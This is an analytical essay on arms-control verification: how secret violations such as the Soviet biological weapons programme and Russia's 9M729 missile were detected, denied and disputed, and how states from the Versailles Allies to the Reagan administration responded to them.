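Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The United States let journalists watch it destroy the stocks, and in August 1972 it showed a former weapons centre to the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, who complained that the visit was superficial. But KGB officers told scientists in Soviet laboratories that the American programme had continued in secret. All the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended such briefings, and some found them crude.

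The United States had itself tried to mislead Moscow. Leitenberg describes a covert operation that used double agents to pass false information about American germ weapons. After November 1969, this information suggested that a secret programme still existed. The operation ended only in mid-1971, about when the Soviet leadership was making its decision. Leitenberg calls the operation "inconceivably stupid". But he found no trace of it in the available Politburo papers, and none of his informants had heard of it, so it may have made no difference.

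Many lower-ranking people probably did believe the charge. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known it was false, because they saw the raw reports, but they had little reason to correct a story that brought money to the programme. As late as May 1990, Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, told Mikhail Gorbachev that the Americans were doing it too.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

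In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. The military did not tell local health officials what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that telling them might have saved lives. The KGB later confiscated the hospital records.

News of the outbreak reached the West within months, and American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, according to the National Security Archive, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. A declassified assessment from about March 1980, now available as the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, found a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that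 the accident involved weapons stocks, but dissented because it saw too little evidence of current production.

The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on tainted meat. When American diplomats raised it, Soviet diplomats accused them of harming the convention and détente. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official account in the United States. They said that sick animals south of the city had caused 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin, with 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who had long asked to investigate, was among the scientists who found their account plausible but wanted more evidence.

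He got it after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports on visits to the city in 1992 and 1993. The hospital records were gone, so the researchers relied on a government list of compensated families, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews in people's homes. They then mapped where 66 victims, including some who survived, had probably been during the daytime in the week of 2 April.

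Of these, 57 fell in a strip about four kilometres long that ran from the military site to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived in it. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, and the classes began on Monday 2 April. Between that day and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday. It blew that way in fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month. Farther out on the same line, sheep and cattle died in six villages, one of them 50 kilometres away.

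Contaminated meat would not explain why the victims were located along the path of the wind, and the autopsies also pointed to inhaled anthrax. The study therefore settled how the victims became infected and where the anthrax came from, but not what the site was for. Officials there said they had been working on a vaccine, which the convention allows, and an accident at a vaccine laboratory could also have released anthrax. The evidence that the programme was offensive came from people who had worked in it.

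### Defectors, an admission and failed visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 (in March according to Zilinskas, in October according to Leitenberg). His debriefings gave Western governments their first inside account of the programme, and on 15 May 1990 the United States and Britain privately confronted Moscow.

Alibek, then still at Biopreparat, helped to deliver the Soviet reply to the foreign ministry. According to Leitenberg's slides, the deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, told Alibek, "I know that none of what is written here is true." Gorbachev first told Western leaders that he would find out, and later that the Soviet Union had no such weapons. But by then Zaikov had sent him a three-page memorandum describing the programme. The Politburo had been discussing the programme since 1986, when it realised that inspectors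 for a future chemical weapons treaty might visit some of the sites. It ordered weapons stocks and filling lines destroyed while the research went on.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In 1992 he admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and on 11 April he ordered the programme to end. In May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had acknowledged that the military was responsible for the outbreak. Alibek defected that autumn and supplied much of what outsiders now know about Biopreparat.

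In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed that Western experts could visit non-military sites at any time, take samples and interview staff, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). They left working groups to arrange reciprocal visits to military sites.

A British minister told Parliament that experts had visited five non-military sites between November 1992 and January 1994 (Hansard (1994)). In 1999 another minister gave the number as four and listed visits only in October 1993 and January 1994 (Hansard). On either count, no Western team entered a military site. Russian negotiators wanted detailed rules and definitions first, and asked for access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The process had ended by 1996.

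Leitenberg thinks the Russian military made these demands to stall. He is probably right, since Yeltsin never kept his promise to dismiss the officials responsible for the programme, and Russia has never published a full account of it. But all three governments had signed up to the principle of reciprocity. An American official had said in 1992 that the United States would not accept Russian visits even to its civilian laboratories unless the first visits in Russia went well (FAS).

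Outsiders still do not know whether the programme ended completely. The 2005 American compliance report said Russia was continuing it. The 2010 edition, as Ford quotes it, called Russia's compliance "unclear" and found no sign that its current dual-use research had a forbidden purpose.

### The American biodefence projects

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States had been running secret biological projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant in Nevada from commercial equipment to learn whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It had made only harmless microbes there. Military intelligence planned to recreate a modified pathogen that Russian scientists had described in print.

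The government said all this was defensive and that the convention therefore allowed it. That argument is reasonable for the pathogen and the plant, because the convention permits biological agents for "protective" purposes. But a separate clause bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, with no exception for defence. Critics, including former arms control officials, said this clause covered a copied bomblet. Officials answered that the copies lacked parts a working weapon would need and were not designed for hostile use.

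The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that the convention's members promise to exchange. In July 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention, and officials told the newspaper that it did so partly to protect secret projects like these.

None of this was as serious as Biopreparat. There is no evidence that the United States was stockpiling germ weapons or preparing to mass-produce them. Still, it was doubtful whether the bomblet complied with the treaty, and secrecy added to the doubt. If Russia had built an undeclared bomblet, American officials would almost certainly have called it evidence of an offensive programme, and a Russian assurance that it was for defence would not have satisfied them.

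### How long the secrets lasted

| Secret | People involved | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bases in the Soviet Union | Almost 1,000 at Lipetsk alone | About 4 years, 1922–1926 | A newspaper and a speech in parliament |
| Weight of Italy's Zara class | Designers, shipyard managers and senior officers; no reliable count | About 5 years, 1931–1936 | An accident that sent one ship to a British dock |
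| Weight of Japan's cruisers and carriers | As above | Mostly until 1945 | Defeat in war |
| Soviet biological weapons programme | 25,000–70,000 employees | About 18 years, 1971–1989, with strong suspicion from 1980 | A defector |
| American biodefence projects | Small teams; no public count | About 4 years, 1997–2001 | Journalists |

The number of people involved is a poor guide to how long a secret will last. The Soviet programme, the largest, outlasted the German bases by 14 years, partly because the Soviet Union, unlike Weimar Germany and the United States, had no free press or opposition politicians. The number of people who knew the programme's full purpose also mattered. If the share at Vector, 30 in 4,200, held across the Soviet programme, only about 180 to 500 people had full clearance. This is a rough guess based on one institute, and many others must have worked out the purpose,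 but few could have proved it to a foreigner.

False tonnage figures were even easier to hide, because only the people who kept the weight records needed to know. A crew could serve on a ship for years without learning that it was 1,500 tons too heavy.

States usually suspected cheating well before they had proof. By 1980, American analysts could see from satellite pictures that something had gone badly wrong at one military compound, but they didn't learn about Biopreparat until Pasechnik told them nine years later.

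## Denying an accusation, and the difficulty of proof

A denial works best when the accuser's evidence is secret. Russia denied violating the INF Treaty from 2013 until the treaty ended in 2019, and the United States never published the intelligence behind its charge. Outsiders had to decide whom to believe without being able to check the accusation or learn anything from the denial. They had reason to be careful about accepting the American charge, because in the 1980s the United States had made two serious charges against the Soviet Union that were probably false.

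### The 9M729 missile

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a press briefing from November 2018, gives the fullest American account of the violation. According to Coats, who then headed the US intelligence agencies, Russia secretly began developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The work was easier to hide because the treaty let a party test a missile of forbidden range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Neither set of tests looked illegal on its own, but together they gave Russia a tested mobile missile with a range that the treaty banned.

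Ford dates the first flights to 2008, a year later than Schneider does. American officials noticed suspicious activity that year but only began to mention it to members of Congress in late 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. They first raised it with Russia in May 2013. In July 2014 the United States publicly declared that Russia had violated the treaty, but it did not present evidence or name the missile. The treaty's consultative commission did not discuss the charge until November 2016, and Russia apparently deployed the missile the next month. The United States seems to have detected the activity quickly, and most of the delay came afterwards.

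Russia replied that it had never tested a ground-launched cruise missile to a forbidden range. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that Christopher Ford, then at the National Security Council, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 on 29 November 2017. Russia then changed its account, acknowledging that the missile existed but denying that it could fly far enough to break the treaty. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said in November 2018 that the missile was an upgrade for the Iskander-M system. He said it had covered "less than 480 km" in a test at maximum range on 18 September 2017.

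By then President Trump had announced, on 20 October 2018, that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and also China's missiles, which the treaty had never covered. At a last meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate its limited range if the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. It said the missile was slightly longer than an older, legal one because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and other NATO officials stayed away. Both governments suspended the treaty on 2 February, and it ended on 2 August.

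Russia probably did violate the treaty. The United States shared its evidence with some NATO allies, who supported the finding, and Podvig and Woolf judge that it was, by all indications, convincing. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was firing the missile at Ukraine, and Ukrainian military sources reported one flight of more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but if that figure is right, the missile can fly at least two and a half times as far as Russia claimed.

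### Why the denials worked

Most of Russia's moves would have made sense for an innocent government too.

| Russian move | What it achieved | Would an innocent state do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole charge | Gave the other side no partial admission to build on | Yes |
| Ask for the evidence | Made the accuser expose its sources or seem to have none | Yes |
| Accuse the accuser | Let undecided governments treat both sides as suspects | Yes, if it had real complaints |
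| Admit only what had become public | Kept the official story consistent with known facts | Probably not; it could have identified the missile earlier |
| Offer a display that could not show range | Made the side that refused look unreasonable | Possibly, but it could also have explained the disputed tests |

All of these moves lower the chance that detection leads to punishment, mainly by giving other governments a reason to wait. Asking for evidence also helps a guilty state learn how its rival caught it, so it can hide the next test better.

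Ryabkov's figure of 480 kilometres was consistent with the American account. The United States agreed that Russia had kept the flights from mobile launchers under 500 kilometres. Its charge rested on the earlier flights from a fixed launcher, and Coats said that Russia had refused to answer questions about them. Podvig and Woolf understand the Russian position to have been that a different missile made those flights. If so, it was a legal missile for ships or aircraft, and Russia could have identified it and shown how it differed from the 9M729. Russia might have wanted to protect that missile's secrets too, but its failure to explain the flights is still better evidence of guilt than its general denials.

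Russia's display of the missile in January 2019 could not settle the matter either. Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that looking at the missile would not confirm how far it could travel. She was right, since a cruise missile's range depends on its fuel and engine, and Russia showed only the canister. But the United States responded by demanding that Russia destroy the missile, and did not propose a better test.

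American policy also gave Russia a reason to deny the accusation from the start. The Obama administration wanted Russia to return to compliance, but Podvig and Woolf report that serious talks apparently depended on Russia first admitting a violation, even an inadvertent one. An admission would have immediately embarrassed Russia's leaders, and its benefits were uncertain. A face-saving arrangement might have been worth trying, though Russia had complained about the treaty for years and may not have wanted to keep it.

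### Russia's counter-charges

Russia had raised two of its three main complaints about American conduct in 2000 and 2001, years before the United States complained about the 9M729, so it did not invent those two as a distraction. Coats dismissed Russia's complaints as "false counter-accusations", which is too sweeping.

Russia's first complaint concerned the intermediate-range target missiles that the United States fired in missile defence tests. This was the weakest complaint, because the treaty let both sides launch rocket boosters from fixed sites for research. The second concerned armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and a large armed drone fits that definition. The United States answered that drones take off and return like aircraft. The negotiators in 1987 almost certainly did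 not have such drones in mind, and Russia was developing its own. Still, Russia's literal reading was at least as good as some American readings of other treaties.

The third and most serious complaint concerned the missile defence site in Romania, which uses a land-based version of the Mk-41, a launcher from which American warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The treaty banned launchers for forbidden missiles as well as the missiles themselves. American officials replied that the land version lacked the equipment to fire a Tomahawk, but outsiders could not verify this. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an Mk-41 in California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said that the launcher in Romania was configured differently. The test shows that the Russian worry was technically sound, though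 it does not prove that the Romanian site violated the treaty. In early 2022 Washington offered to discuss letting Russia confirm that there were no Tomahawks there, in return for similar access to two Russian bases, and it would have given up little by making such an offer in 2014.

### Evidence that an accuser cannot publish

The United States had to prove that the missiles tested from the fixed and mobile launchers were the same, which a photograph of either test would not have shown. The Diplomat (2018) suggests that this difficulty may partly explain why the Obama administration released no "smoking gun". Proof would probably have required radar tracks, intercepted signals or information from people inside the programme. Publishing any of these could have shown Russia which signals to encrypt or which employees to investigate. The Krasnoyarsk radar violation had been easier to prove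 in public because it concerned the location of a very large building.

Each government accused the other of using the dispute to gather intelligence. Coats said Russia wanted more information to work out how the United States had detected the violation. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reported that Russian officials said the United States had made up the charge to learn more about Russian missiles. Neither suspicion was absurd, but an outsider could not tell from them who was right about the missile's range.

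The two sides also disagreed about how much the United States had told Russia in private. By 2018 the State Department said it had given Russia the internal name of the missile's launch vehicle, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Podvig and Woolf write that, before late 2017, the department had not formally told Russia the missile's designation or the nature of the alleged violation. Both statements could be true, since Russian officials could have used the coordinates to find the tests in their own records. Podvig and Woolf consider it "virtually certain" that Russia knew which missile the Americans meant, but the vagueness let Russia claim that it did not.

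In hindsight, the United States probably kept the missile's name secret for too long. Naming it forced the only real change in Russia's story, and officials have not reported any loss of intelligence as a result. They may have had reasons for waiting that they could not give.

Sharing evidence with allies persuaded governments that already trusted Washington, but it could do little to persuade the rest. Published evidence can also be wrong. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted conversations and showed satellite pictures to the UN Security Council as proof of Iraqi weapons programmes, and most of his main claims turned out to be wrong.

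### Soviet tests and Nevada rock

The false alarms over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit came largely from the difficulty of estimating an explosion's yield from far away. A distant seismometer measures how much the ground moves, and analysts need a formula to convert this into yield. The United States had its best data from its own test site in Nevada, where it knew the yields. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. Beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the mantle is colder and absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size looks larger from far away.

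Seismologists have published separate formulas for the two sites. Here m is the magnitude of the waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and Y is the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀Y

A legal test of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk would have registered a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who put that number into the Nevada formula would have calculated a yield of about 465 kilotons, three times the limit.

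American agencies knew about the difference and corrected for it, but outside seismologists such as Lynn Sykes of Columbia University argued that the correction was too small. If analysts had subtracted 0.2 (half the gap between the two formulas at this yield) from the magnitude, they would still have estimated the legal test at about 265 kilotons. American officials also put the uncertainty of a single estimate at a factor of two, so even with the right formula a 150-kiloton test might have looked like 300. The Reagan administration nevertheless called Soviet testing a "likely violation" in 1984.

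The treaty's 1974 protocol offered a remedy by requiring each side to disclose the yields of two past tests in each distinct geological area, which would have let the other calibrate its formula. But this duty began only when the treaty entered into force, and according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over Soviet cheating kept the treaty stalled in the US Senate. Doubts about Soviet compliance therefore delayed the release of data that could have resolved them.

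The two governments broke the deadlock in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The governments had agreed that both yields should lie between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Americans put a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and they could work out the yield from how fast it shortened, without any assumption about distant rock.

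The Soviet explosion registered about magnitude 6.0. The Nevada formula would put that at about 370 kilotons, more than twice the treaty limit, while the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 117, which is within the agreed range. The measured explosion gave analysts a fixed point for recalculating the yields of earlier tests, though it could not establish the yield of every one. A few Soviet tests may still have gone slightly over 150 kilotons. The parties had foreseen this in the 1970s, when they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

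American officials could have made this error in good faith. They had a real measurement and a formula that worked in the United States, but they expressed more confidence than the method justified. Many already distrusted the treaty, so they had little incentive to look for the mistake.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the United States had physical evidence of toxin attacks in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance, after which people vomited, bled and died. American officials said that the substance contained trichothecenes, poisons that some moulds produce, and that the Soviet Union had supplied them to its allies. They estimated that toxin and chemical attacks had killed more than 10,000 people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. The 1984 compliance report, which Ford quotes, accused Moscow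 of involvement in "the production, transfer and use of toxins".

The physical evidence weakened under scrutiny. Two American university laboratories reported trichothecenes in some samples, but a US Army laboratory and British government scientists found none in the samples they tested. Microscopic examination showed that the yellow spots were mostly pollen. Matthew Meselson, who later investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and the bee biologist Thomas Seeley proposed that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. The pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do when bees digest them, which counted against American officials' suggestion that the attackers had added pollen to make the poison easier to inhale. In 1984, while the researchers were in a Thai village, bees flying too high to see showered them with yellow droppings.

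Bee droppings do not explain the deaths that refugees reported. Some of the victims may have died of disease, conventional weapons or other chemicals. A few researchers still defend the original charge, and the United States has never withdrawn it. But the accuser carries the burden of proof, and the toxin claim is probably false because it rests on a few laboratory results that others could not reproduce.

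The sentence Ford quotes from the 1984 report also accused the Soviet Union, correctly, of maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme. Scientists who found the yellow rain evidence weak had some reason to doubt this charge too. A false accusation can therefore help a state that is cheating in some other way.

### Charges of secret low-yield tests

The same problems of evidence arise in the dispute over small nuclear tests. On 6 February 2026, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one at Lop Nur in June 2020, and repeated older charges against Russia. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive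 Test Ban Treaty (CTBT). In 2019 the State Department had said only that China had "probably carried out" weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018.

DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. Liang, using data from a 2012 US National Academies of Sciences study, reports that decoupling in salt has reduced the apparent yield by a factor of up to 70, but that the expected factor in hard rock is only 20 to 40. China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other hard rock.

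The Semipalatinsk formula gives a rough estimate of the yield, although seismologists fitted it to much larger explosions. A magnitude of 2.75, the American figure for the 2020 event, would correspond to about 5 tonnes of explosive without decoupling. With a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, the real yield would have been about 110 to 220 tonnes. According to the National Academies study, tests of 100 to 1,000 tonnes can help a country improve its warhead designs. The American account is therefore physically plausible and the alleged test would have been useful, but the calculation assumes that there was an explosion.

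The seismic record does not establish that a nuclear test took place. The test-ban organisation's sensors picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which it is confident of detecting a nuclear test. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state, told the Geneva conference that the signal fitted a "single fire explosion", not mining or an earthquake (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Nuclear Testing*). His description does not explain the second event. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the Lop Nur region that was consistent with an explosion. It cautioned that earthquakes can produce similar patterns, especially when only one good station records them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

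Satellite images have not settled whether China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez examined images of the site for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. They found nothing conclusive either way, according to the study as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*, and acknowledged that a test could have taken place outside the area they examined. In October 2026, Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, said in the association's *The CTBT at 30* that nobody had independently confirmed the charges against China or Russia.

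China's complaint that the charge is a pretext for new American tests has some basis. In October 2025 Trump had ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that order immediately before he accused China. Eleven days later Yeaw said the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests, according to Space War's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). This motive justifies asking for better evidence, but it does not make the charge false. China denied the test without commenting on the seismic events.

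### What "zero yield" means

Nuclear weapon states can legally conduct subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium but any chain reaction dies out. In a hydronuclear test, the chain reaction briefly sustains itself and releases a little nuclear energy, sometimes less than the chemical explosive does. The American charges against Russia concern hydronuclear tests.

The CTBT does not define "nuclear explosion", so whether it bans hydronuclear tests depends on what the negotiators understood the term to mean. Kimball says that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty understand the treaty to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, describes the same understanding, but it cites US State Department fact sheets, which are weaker evidence than a joint statement by the five governments would be.

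When the negotiations began, the United States wanted to allow nuclear explosions equivalent to about two kilograms of TNT, while France wanted an exemption of 100 tonnes or more. Both endorsed a complete ban in August 1995, and the other nuclear powers followed.

The United States itself once used a looser standard. During a testing moratorium in 1960 and 1961, scientists at Los Alamos secretly conducted 35 hydronuclear experiments, the largest of which had a nuclear yield equivalent to less than 200 grams of explosive. The Eisenhower administration decided that these were not nuclear tests. If Russia conducted similar experiments today and gave the same explanation, the United States would call them violations of the zero-yield standard. Although the American experiments took place under an informal moratorium 35 years before the CTBT, they show how easily a government can persuade itself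 that a very small explosion is not a nuclear test.

Distant seismometers can't detect such tests, so the American charge against Russia must rest on other intelligence, which Washington has not published. Russia and China both reject the charge, according to Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*. An outsider can't tell whether Russia conducted no such tests, followed a looser definition of what is banned, or knowingly violated the definition that the United States uses.

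Short-notice inspections under the CTBT could help investigate suspected underground explosions, but they cannot begin until nine more states ratify the treaty. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States is trying to improve its remote sensing. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to learn how to recognise decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*. Analysts will again have to work out how far results from Nevada apply to rock on another continent.

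Measurements at the test sites would avoid that problem. Kimball recommends voluntary transparency measures there, as do Mukhatzhanova and Alvira. Independent experts had proposed such measures by 2005, but some governments called them premature at the time. Visitors with radiation detectors near a hydronuclear test could check whether it had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. It may be too late to check the June 2020 event this way, because the evidence fades with time and China has little reason to invite inspectors.

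## What other states did once they knew

In January 1961, while governments were negotiating a nuclear test ban, Fred Iklé published an article called "After Detection—What?" Experts were working out how to catch violations, but he thought they were neglecting the harder problem of what to do about them. A government tempted to cheat also considers how its rivals will react if they find out. Even a very high chance of detection won't deter it if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" that reaction (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

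Iklé had described the possible reactions to a violation a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a memorandum for RAND. World opinion might turn against the violator, and the injured country might respond politically. It might also take military measures, either to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement or to go further. He expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. He thought sanctions would influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured government might drop sanctions to protect policies it cared about more.

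Restoring the military balance does not deter cheating either. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". This makes L, the loss from punishment, zero in the deterrence condition, so the violator can expect to gain from cheating unless detection and response are both certain. To deter cheating, the injured country must be ready to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. That means spending more on weapons and risking a faster arms race, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice". The violator knows that punishing it would hurt the injured country too.

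Roberts adds that in a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. Iklé, who was writing about a contest between two superpowers, did not foresee this difficulty.

### The available responses

A government that discovers a violation usually protests in private first, which lets the other side correct itself without backing down in public. This works well for technical problems but less well against a deliberate programme, as the United States and Britain found when they privately confronted Moscow about its biological weapons in 1990.

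Publicity makes a violation more embarrassing but may not bring other governments into the dispute. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration sent officials to brief China and allies in Europe and Asia about Soviet violations. According to Koch and colleagues, the NATO allies agreed that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal but were not persuaded that Moscow was preparing a nationwide missile defence. The allies' opinion made little or no difference to the outcome.

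An accuser can also refuse to sign a new agreement until the violator complies with an old one. This threat is credible only if the accuser is willing to go without the new agreement. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past commitments "an essential prerequisite" for future ones. Nine months later he signed the INF Treaty while the Krasnoyarsk radar was still standing.

A state that accuses another of a violation can match it or build a different weapon to offset it, which suits an accuser that already wants the weapon. In 2018 the Trump administration justified a new nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines partly as a response to Russia's 9M729. Because the new missile was sea-based, the United States could develop it without leaving the INF Treaty.

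Economic sanctions have a mixed record. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States, said they helped bring about the 1994 nuclear deal. The Obama administration considered economic measures over Russia's 9M729 missile, but Koch and colleagues found no public sign that it took any.

When a state withdraws from a treaty over a violation, it frees both itself and the violator from the limit. After the INF Treaty ended, Russia could legally keep the disputed missile. A state can instead preserve the treaty by dropping its objection, as the United States did with Russia's RS-24 missile. At the other extreme, the victors of the First World War could threaten to occupy more of Germany over violations.

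### Britain, France and the Treaty of Versailles

The Allies had more power to enforce the Treaty of Versailles than most later accusers had to enforce their agreements. They had inspectors in Germany and troops in the Rhineland, and Germany was too weak to resist them. At first they used this power with some success. Germany missed the 31 March 1920 deadline for cutting its army to 100,000 men. At a conference in Spa that summer, the Allies gave it more time but threatened to occupy more territory if it failed again. Germany then met most of their demands. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over disarmament and reparations, and a new German government accepted their terms.

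These threats worked because Britain and France made them together, but the two governments disagreed about how long to enforce the treaty. France had suffered most of the destruction on the western front and wanted strict enforcement for as long as possible. Britain wanted the inspections to end within months. Its leaders worried about Soviet influence, a communist revolution in Germany and an overly powerful France, and many thought the treaty was too harsh. Some suspected that France meant to keep the left bank of the Rhine permanently.

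The partnership weakened further in 1923, when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations and Germany shut out their inspectors in response. Afterward, France felt unable to act against Germany without British support.

In 1924 the Allies tried an incentive, hinting that their troops would leave the northern Rhineland in January 1925 if German disarmament was satisfactory. The inspectors' December 1924 report showed that it was not, so the troops stayed. Germany then proposed a security pact, which became the Locarno treaties of October 1925. In them, Germany accepted its western borders and promised to keep its forces out of the Rhineland.

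Locarno gave the Allies their best chance to enforce the disarmament clauses. They had a recent list of violations, and Germany badly wanted recognition as a normal European power. But they never seriously insisted on compliance as a condition of the pact, and they agreed to put off the difficult disarmament questions. Their troops left the northern Rhineland by 31 January 1926, with most of those questions still open, and the inspectors left Germany a year later. The League of Nations inherited the right to investigate but never used it. The Allies had given up most of their ability to detect violations, and when their last troops left the Rhineland in 1930, they also gave up their easiest means of punishing Germany for them.

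Koch and colleagues concede that Britain was probably right to fear that a long occupation would destabilise Germany. This is a fair defence of British leniency, but it does not explain why the Allies agreed to the Locarno pact without getting more in return.

Hitler rearmed in secret at first. In February 1935 Britain and France offered him a new security agreement with equal limits on forces, which would have replaced the limits he was breaking. In March he renounced the military clauses of Versailles, introduced conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa in April and agreed to oppose any further unilateral changes to the treaty.

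Two months later Britain abandoned the common position and signed its own agreement with Germany. The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935 allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35% of British tonnage, including submarines, which the Treaty of Versailles had banned. The treaty had allowed Germany about 108,000 tons of major warships, assuming each was built to the maximum size for replacements. The new limit was roughly 420,000 tons, almost four times as much.

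The British argued that Germany would build the ships anyway, and that an agreed limit on its fleet was better than none. They had a point, because only force was likely to restore the old limits. But the agreement legalised Germany's past violations and undid the common front of Stresa. It also showed that a country could get better terms by breaking a treaty than by keeping it. Germany soon exceeded the new limits on the size of individual ships, and Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

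When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, France was willing to act only if Britain joined in, and Britain referred the matter to the League. Historians generally think the small German force would have withdrawn if the French army had advanced. The Allies had greatly overestimated German strength, partly because Hitler had stopped hiding his forces and begun to exaggerate them.

### The United States abandons SALT II

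In 1986 the United States responded to Soviet violations by giving up the SALT limits on its own forces. The limits were not legally binding, because the SALT I Interim Agreement had expired and SALT II was unratified. But Reagan recalled in a 1986 statement that he had promised in 1982 not to undercut either agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint (Reagan Library, 1986).

Under the policy, the navy withdrew a Poseidon missile submarine in September 1985 because a new Trident submarine would have pushed the United States over SALT II's limit on multiple-warhead missiles, according to the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*. Reagan had asked the Defense Department to study responses to Soviet violations. The department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to drop the SALT limits, while the State Department wanted to keep them.

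On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on "standards contained in the SALT structure", according to the State Department's record. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that he still retired two more Poseidon submarines, which kept the country within the SALT limits for several months. He also promised not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union had.

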